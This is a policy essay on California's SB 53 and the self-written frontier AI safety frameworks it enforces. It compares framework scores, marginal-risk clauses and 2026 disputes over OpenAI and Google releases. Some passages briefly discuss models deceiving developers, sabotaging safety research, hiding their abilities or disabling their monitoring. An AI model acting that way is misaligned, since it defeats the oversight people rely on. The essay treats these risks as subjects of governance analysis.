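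Disclosure laws in other fields have had similar trouble. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites Fung and colleagues, who analyzed 18 such policies and found that disclosures often failed because the information was poor or companies found loopholes.

Basic compliance should be better under SB 53 than under the Modern Slavery Act, because SB 53 has fines and anyone can check in an afternoon whether each of the few large developers has posted a framework. The Modern Slavery Act is more relevant as a warning about content, since many of the statements published under it are weak.

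The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 is closer to SB 53, because it makes the largest social media platforms keep promises they wrote themselves. If a platform's terms of service say it will remove a certain kind of post, it must run systems designed to remove those posts. It may also remove posts or ban users only as its terms allow, with some exceptions, such as for illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

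The British government chose this rule after a dispute over who should set the standard. An earlier version of the bill would have made platforms address certain content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics said this threatened free speech, and in November 2022 the government dropped those duties and relied on the platforms' own terms of service instead. California moved in a similar direction when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

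A platform that must enforce its own terms can still loosen them. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, such a duty would have given Ofcom no grounds to object. There is little other experience of the duty, because it applies only to platforms on a register that Ofcom had not published by the end of 2025.

The Online Safety Act's duty to enforce terms is in addition to other duties on illegal content and the protection of children, for which Ofcom writes codes of practice. A platform with very loose terms would still have to meet those other duties, which have no equivalent in SB 53. Users can also see many of a platform's failures for themselves, because a post that should have been removed is still there, whereas few people outside an AI company would notice if it skipped a test.

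### When a company's procedures become proof of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a slower way for companies to gain control over the standards that apply to them. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and training programs, which became so common that lawyers and judges began to expect them of a law-abiding employer. Eventually some judges accepted them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked. Edelman called her theory legal endogeneity, because it holds that the law's content comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

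*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the worker suing had little clout and when the legal claim required them to rule on something inside the organization that they could not observe.

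Workers appear to have lost cases because of this deference. Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such procedures. Part of the gap could arise because judges find it easier to defer when the employer already has the stronger case. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book *Working Law*, summarizes the book's broader thesis that such procedures can look like a ban on discrimination while changing little in the workplace.

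SB 53 skips this long process of winning over judges, because it makes the developer's document the legal standard from the first day. Edelman's work is more relevant to the other laws that could apply to AI developers, especially negligence law, which requires reasonable care. If someone used a model in an attack and the victims sued, the developer could show the court its published framework and its record of following it. The judge would then have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, which is hard to observe from outside. Edelman and her colleagues found that judges are most likely to defer in that situation.

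Courts might defer less to AI developers than to employers. The victims of a catastrophe could probably afford better lawyers and experts than a single worker with a grievance, and a state government might be among those suing. If the developer had broken its own framework, that could also help the victims' case. And employers' procedures had decades to become the accepted sign of a responsible company, while the first safety framework dates only from 2023. That difference will shrink if every large developer publishes a similar framework and courts come to see them as normal industry practice.

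## Arguments for letting developers write the standard

These precedents suggest that companies often write weak rules for themselves. Supporters of laws like SB 53, and opponents of stricter alternatives, have offered five main arguments for letting AI developers write their own rules anyway. Many of them defend the approach as a first step rather than a permanent arrangement.

### Nobody knows the right standard yet

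In July 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models go out of date within months. It said that agreeing on good standards could take years and called for governments to require disclosure until then.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he warned that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can commit a country to a bad course. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to learn new skills while in use. If developers achieve this by letting a model read much more text at once, current approaches might still work. If the model instead updates itself in real time, a pre-release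 test could soon be out of date.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a technical rule that is already aging. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly fell below the same threshold in SB 1047, yet beat many frontier models at coding. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in four years.

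But a legislature can set a minimum standard without knowing the best one. It could require every developer to test whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to explain why its safeguards are good enough, without specifying which test to use. That rule would still apply if testing methods changed. The case for waiting is also weaker for security than for loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues note that researchers have already catalogued many ways to protect model weights, while experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is.

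Acting too late can also lock in a bad design. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the early internet, which its designers built for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers kept responding to individual incidents, and the underlying weaknesses remained. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, suggested passing rules a little early so that governments can see how they work and correct them. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to be reactive, and that imposing a policy on millions of people requires more confidence in a forecast than acting on one in private life.

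The argument from ignorance also weakens as people learn more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic, the company he runs, chose transparency because the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's accompanying proposal of the same name concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

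Ball was less sure, writing the same month in *What Should Be Done*, an essay on his site Hyperdimensional, that no one quite knows "what good looks like" in AI safety and that a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. He may be right about detailed technical standards, but that doesn't justify having no minimum.

### Developers know more than regulators

Bommasani and colleagues found that the leading developers know the most about their models' abilities and risks. Ball concludes that these companies are currently best placed to write good frameworks, and he doubts that the federal government could do it soon. He reports that officials hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and fired him within days. Ball disclosed in the same essay that he would soon work for OpenAI,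 so he has an interest in the question.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the public's reliance on developers for this knowledge "may be disturbing", but they expect it to continue even if governments regulate strictly and outside testing grows far beyond its current capacity. They also warn that a law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. Self-written standards can create the same problem, because a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly if its framework requires expensive safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

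Companies that know the most about a danger may also hide it. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies emphasized doubt in their public campaigns. The researchers do not claim that AI companies have the same motives, but they find developers "simply inadequate" at fully understanding their technology alone, partly because outside researchers are more numerous and more diverse.

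AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that a government program can hardly certify a model as safe if developers cannot predict or eliminate their models' false answers. The objection is reasonable, but it also makes a developer's own assurances less convincing.

The knowledge argument is a good reason to have developers write the first draft. It doesn't show that they should also have the final say, which Braithwaite's proposal would have given to an agency.

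### The public can compare published frameworks

Bommasani and colleagues argue that if companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, weak practices will stand out and companies will enter a "race to the top". Anthropic similarly wrote in March 2025 that transparency could lead companies into "positive-sum competitions". A legal duty also applies to companies that would otherwise disclose little. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, gives the example of xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing.

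Disclosure could also help governments write better laws later. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of AI regulation, at least for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Reason Foundation likewise praises SB 53 for collecting information before the state commits to detailed rules.

Frameworks are hard to compare when each company uses its own scale. If one developer promises new safeguards once a model gives a novice "real help" with a known weapon, and another once a model "substantially" raises the risk of an attack, a reader can't tell which threshold is lower. The working group recommended clear disclosure standards, which would have made comparison easier, but SB 53 sets none for thresholds.

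SB 53 also lacks the regular outside checks that the "race to the top" depends on. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates the law, which also requires developers to publish summaries of their test results, but nobody routinely verifies them. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

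Even with reliable information, it is unclear who would reward the safest company. Customers may avoid a chatbot that gives bad answers, but most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* suggests that buyers and investors may come to expect risk assessments, which would put some pressure on developers to be safer. The threat of fines, however, gives developers a reason to promise less, since they could be fined for breaking any additional promises.

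While frameworks were voluntary, public comparison was not enough to bring every company up to a basic level. Some of the frameworks that METR compared still lacked capability thresholds.

### A legal duty prevents quiet retreats

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that responsible developers already published frameworks and test results voluntarily but could stop at any time. The company said the law would prevent them from abandoning these commitments "quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew.

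When it endorsed the bill that September, Anthropic (2025) said that safety programs cost money and that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut those programs back so they can compete. If the law requires every large developer to publish its framework, none can gain an advantage by stopping. This is a benefit even if, as Brookings notes, much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

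The law protects the duty to publish much better than it protects the promises themselves. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal said that a legal requirement would ensure companies could not quietly withdraw their disclosures. That is true of the framework as a whole, but a developer can still drop a commitment by revising the document, and so gain an advantage by lawfully lowering its safeguards. The developer must publish a justification for the change, but this helps only if the justification is candid or someone compares the two versions.

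The same December post describes another limitation. Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further than the law requires. SB 53's rules on revision probably cover only the promises that a company chooses to put in its legal framework. Anthropic could therefore drop a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without publishing a justification, as long as it didn't mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

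Anthropic endorsed the law but wanted a stronger one, with developers giving more detail about their tests and safeguards and regulators able to update the rules.

### No official decides who may release AI

SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before they release a model. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, explains why some people consider this an advantage, though he was arguing against a federal approval system, not defending SB 53. He writes that technical decisions inevitably become political once companies need permission. As an example, he says a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's frontier models.

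AEI notes that established companies can absorb the cost of getting licensed more easily than startups. Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that under licensing very few people would have full access to the most powerful models, giving them far more power than everyone else. Carpenter and Ezell find in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically.

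These objections to licensing are serious, but officials can block a model without a licensing law, as they did in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing. According to the Center for American Progress, the order stated that it created no mandatory licensing, but on June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The Cato Institute reports that the controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards.

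Cato opposes licensing but called this informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A licensing law would at least have required the government to give public reasons and let companies appeal. California could not have prevented the episode, because state law does not limit federal powers. A federal version of SB 53 would have prevented it only if Congress had also restricted the use of export controls. Amodei's own proposal would let the government block a release, but only over four specified risks and with protections against political favoritism.

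The argument is also much weaker against outside standards that don't involve approval. A legislature could set a minimum and let courts decide whether a company had met it, without an official approving each release. A clear minimum might leave officials less discretion than SB 53 does, because California's Attorney General, an elected politician, must now decide which companies' ambiguous promises to investigate.

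### Critics who want less regulation

Some critics think even SB 53 requires too much. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, lobbied against the bill, warning that it would duplicate other reporting and stifle innovation. But several opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced, including Ball and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

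Neil Chilson published a more detailed critique, *More on SB 53*, in the newsletter Out of Control before the bill passed. He mostly objected to the parts that legislators had written, such as the reporting rules, rather than to the contents of frameworks. One problem was that the bill required a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model without saying who had to do the modifying. If someone else altered a model whose weights were public, the original developer might seem to owe a report on changes it knew nothing about. A court would probably reject that reading, since the duty applies when a developer releases a model, but legislators could have ruled it out by adding a sentence to the statute.

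It is also unclear whether the law covers companies that adapt someone else's model. Chilson thought it placed no duties on them, but a reader replied that the definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning. If the reader is right, a large bank that fine-tuned a frontier model could become a large frontier developer. The answer could matter to many of the roughly 9,100 American companies that had sales above $500 million in 2024.

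Chilson also feared that employees would use the whistleblower rules to delay layoffs, because a court can quickly block a dismissal if shown "reasonable cause". He proposed requiring stronger evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal. That might prevent some abuse, but it could discourage genuine reports, which are especially important under a law that doesn't require audits.

His broadest objection was that the risks are small and the law would do little to reduce them, so its costs would outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found have since made it harder to call the risks small. His doubt that the law would reduce them much is more persuasive, and many people who want stricter rules share it.

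Reason Foundation broadly supports SB 53 but warns that its reporting requirement could bury useful information in routine filings unless officials analyze them. Developers must file regular summaries of risks from internal use even when nothing has changed. Reason also expects compliance to become harder if many more states pass similar laws with their own definitions of a frontier developer.

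## How much the published frameworks commit developers to

SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so its effect depends on how much those frameworks commit them to. METR checked which components each framework contains, but a vague paragraph could count as much as a detailed plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, grades how detailed the frameworks are.

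### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each. A framework got 0 if it didn't mention a subject, 25 if it gave limited information, and 50 if it described a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

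The overall score is a weighted average in which four areas count equally.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Setting limits and thresholds | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
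| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row gives the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. That is good evidence that developers could write stronger frameworks, but it may exaggerate how easily they could follow them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models can promise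 more because it is less likely to have to act on those promises. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Some of the lowest scorers, such as Magic and Cohere, are probably too small for SB 53 to cover. But leaving out the smaller companies changes little, since the median score of the five leading developers is 21 percent.

All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they are willing to accept. A complete definition combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Some developers specify how bad the harm would be. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI used a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in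 damage for some kinds of attack. None of the twelve put a probability on the harm it would accept or set a firm number for its safeguards against misuse, such as how often attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help may succeed.

### What the scores leave out

The study grades only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than it commits to in writing. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

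A framework can also score well on a criterion without being adequate. Stelling and colleagues give credit for a clear capability threshold, even if it is so high that a model could become dangerous before reaching it. The hypothetical company with the weak framework would earn some of that credit. Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean that its framework removes a third of the risk, because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach.

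Several companies have since revised their frameworks. The study graded Anthropic on its May 2025 version. In February 2026, the company replaced that version and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as an improvement overall that still relies on the company's internal judgment.

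The framework that SaferAI graded may not be the one that the law enforces. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has written a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California and the EU. SaferAI graded OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond the law.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer grades. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026 and marked their safety frameworks separately. For their frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which had published a framework when SaferAI did its study, each got an F.

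Letter grades and percentages aren't directly comparable, but the five companies in both studies rank in nearly the same order. The institute used evidence up to June 3, 2026, so it could consider the recent revisions. According to its full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the leading companies' frameworks had become fuller but still had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

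### Wording that decides whether anyone can prove a breach

To penalize a developer for breaking its framework, the Attorney General has to show that the framework required something the developer didn't do. The framework's wording can make that impossible. For example, xAI's August 2025 framework stated that the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". Because of the word "may", xAI would comply whether or not it shut the system down. Changing "may" to "will" would create a duty, but xAI could still avoid it by deciding that the risk was justifiable.

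In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises that it "will" work with third parties to stress-test its safeguards, but only "if we deem" that a release warrants it and if "high quality third-party testing is available". If OpenAI released a model without any such testing, an outsider trying to establish a breach would have to prove that OpenAI itself had thought the testing was warranted and that a good enough tester was available. The Attorney General could subpoena internal records and might find a memo recommending the test. But if OpenAI's staff sincerely believed that the model didn't need testing, OpenAI would have kept its promise, even if every outside expert disagreed.

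OpenAI's central promise, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, has a similar problem. OpenAI defines "severe", so an outsider can tell which harms count. But if OpenAI estimated that a release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing thousands of people, an outsider could not tell from the definition whether that risk was small enough. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether it is, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

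A court might try to give a vague word an objective meaning, as the FTC did when it held Eli Lilly to its promise of confidentiality. OpenAI's framework makes this harder because it also states who decides. The Attorney General could more easily prove that the committee never met than that it reached the wrong answer.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) contains both kinds of commitment. The company conducts its risk management process "as appropriate" during development, so it could explain almost any omission by arguing that the missing step wasn't appropriate. But it also commits to assessing a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Releasing such a model to the public without an assessment would plainly break the framework. After the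 assessment, though, the framework only requires the company to judge that the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level".

Anthropic similarly makes some firm commitments and sets some looser goals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which anyone can check. Anthropic also has a public list of safety goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments". About once a year, it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, without focusing on the results.

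In all three frameworks, outsiders can most easily check promises to follow a procedure, such as running a test or publishing a report. The developer usually judges for itself whether it has kept a promise to make a model safe enough. A law that enforces the frameworks will therefore mostly enforce procedures, unless developers choose to include measurable safety targets.

Some commitments are hard to check because the developer hasn't yet written the details. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for models at its High capability level, but not for its top level, Critical. OpenAI wrote only that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model became that capable.

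In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. This is evidence that a framework can affect what a company does even where its wording is loose. But outsiders had no detailed list of measures, written in advance, to compare with OpenAI's response.

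### How marginal-risk clauses work

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or go ahead with a model, because rivals' models already pose a similar risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it a sensible measure in general, such as when a developer compares its model with the tools available in 2023. They are more worried about comparisons with competitors, which are unusual in other industries. For example, an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it needed fewer safety measures because more passengers had died on a rival's flights.

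By October 2025, at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had written some comparison of this kind into their frameworks. OpenAI's is the most explicit about the steps:

1. Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
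4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

An outsider could catch OpenAI skipping the public acknowledgment if the change came to light some other way. Outsiders could also partly check the comparison with the rival's safeguards, since OpenAI must share information about it. But OpenAI itself makes the crucial judgment about overall risk.

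OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't clearly require a public announcement when this changes the decision, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of rivals' models without formally using the marginal-risk clause.

Google DeepMind attaches fewer conditions. If a model crosses one of its misuse thresholds, the company considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to its framework, releasing the model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Under the framework, matching the security of comparable models can also be enough to protect a model's weights from theft. The clause doesn't require Google DeepMind to be stricter than its rivals or to announce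 that it relied on the comparison.

Anthropic uses the comparison with its competitors to justify going ahead with a model. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but proceeds partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain this in its next risk report. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and list the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These conditions make the decision more visible and harder for the chief executive to make alone, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can accept.

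Competitors' behavior can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) adds that if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors lacks such measures.

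### What happens if every developer has one

Suppose three large developers each have 100 million users, and one user in a million wants help with an attack, for a total of 300 would-be attackers. Each developer's safeguards stop 99 percent of its attackers, so three succeed. Then a newcomer releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and the three developers use their marginal-risk clauses to relax their safeguards until these stop only 60 percent.

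If every attacker who is refused would switch to the newcomer's model, all 300 will succeed whether or not the large developers relax their safeguards. If none of them would switch, relaxing the safeguards raises the number who succeed from 3 to 120. The case for a marginal-risk clause therefore depends heavily on how determined attackers are. A well-funded group would probably find the weaker model, but an impulsive person might give up after a refusal.

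Some risks would rise even if every attacker switched from one model to another. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. Someone could also combine two models with slightly different abilities to do something neither could do alone.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose each of five developers honestly thinks that a 10 percent rise in overall risk is too small to matter. The first relaxes its safeguards and raises the risk by 10 percent. The second measures from that new level and does the same, and so on. After all five have done this, overall risk is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times what it was.

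OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would slow this process. If every developer had the same requirement, started with equally strong safeguards and judged its rivals correctly, none could relax its safeguards, because none would have a weaker rival. The process could start only if a developer broke the requirement or a newcomer with weaker safeguards arrived. The others could then weaken their safeguards to just above the weakest company's level. Google DeepMind's wording on security would let them match that level.

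A developer could also start the process by mistake. To use a clause correctly, it has to know how capable a rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Developers can find this hard to judge even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it used stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, so a developer could easily think a competitor is less careful than it is. If the developer then relaxes its own safeguards, it gives the competitor a reason to do the same.

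Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two developers applied that test to equally dangerous models already on the market, neither model would cross the threshold, because neither would be unique. Williams and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear how Meta uses the test in practice.

SB 53 does not prohibit clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards. A developer that uses such a clause as written is still following its framework, so the whole industry could comply with the law even while overall risk was growing.

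### Whether uncertainty justifies the discretion

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some discretion. Google DeepMind writes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need, but came to think such lists were too rigid. A company that promises a particular safeguard two years in advance may have to pay for something obsolete, or treat a harmless model as dangerous because a test was badly designed.

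Anthropic also argues that no developer can keep the world safe alone. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But according to Williams and colleagues, the Forum has also warned that comparisons between companies could lead to "risk creep".

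The argument from uncertainty is persuasive for some parts of a framework and weak for others. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will not escape human control, so a developer can hardly promise a method for doing it. The median score for measures against that risk was only 6 percent. The argument is weak for governance, because banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Yet seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audits, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, although keeping that promise requires no scientific breakthrough.

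Stelling and colleagues think today's frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account. Loose wording helps with learning because it lets a company change course when a test proves misleading. But SB 53 now uses frameworks as legal standards, and loose wording makes them hard to enforce.

It is also uncertain how much the frameworks reduce risk in practice, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that they can sometimes slow a company down. But if their effectiveness is uncertain, a developer's record of following its framework is weak evidence that its models are safe.

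Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

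## Enforcing commitments that the company wrote itself

SB 53 had its first public test about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

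OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for extended periods without human direction. In the safety report it published with the model, the company explained that the safeguards apply when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" such autonomy. It conceded that the wording of the framework itself was "ambiguous". The two readings differ by one condition:

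- **Midas Project:** if a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must add the safeguards.
- **OpenAI:** if a model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy, OpenAI must add the safeguards.

That condition would make a breach harder for an outsider to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's public rating and the missing safeguards are enough. On OpenAI's reading, the outsider must also show that the model was autonomous, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

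OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can hack but soon loses track of its task is less likely to escape human control than one that can work alone for days. But a model that is skilled at hacking may need only a few minutes to disable its monitoring software, which is a reason to want the safeguards even for a less autonomous model.

By its own admission, OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

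OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking differently. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating anyway. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have added the safeguards.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear and criticized OpenAI for neither following it nor updating it before the release. OpenAI could have rewritten the clause first. SB 53 would have required it to publish a justification for the change, but not to get anyone's approval.

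In court, the Attorney General would have to prove the breach, so doubts about the model's autonomy would help OpenAI. OpenAI might not benefit from doubts about the wording, because the usual objection to being fined under a rule too vague to follow is weaker when the company wrote the rule.

### Enforcement since February

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 it had not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no company appears to have been fined under SB 53.

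Google faced a similar complaint in February. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

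The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a separate model card, a week after releasing Deep Think. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, SB 53 probably required Google to publish a transparency report a week earlier. But only Google knew which model was running, and Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

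The Midas Project's second accusation against OpenAI, in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company had published in May. The framework lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version, and later GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

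The wording of OpenAI's commitments weakens the complaint about missing tiers. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and has not defined any for manipulation. It also doesn't explicitly promise to publish a model's tier. It could therefore argue that it assigned the tiers internally, or that they weren't practicable for some risks.

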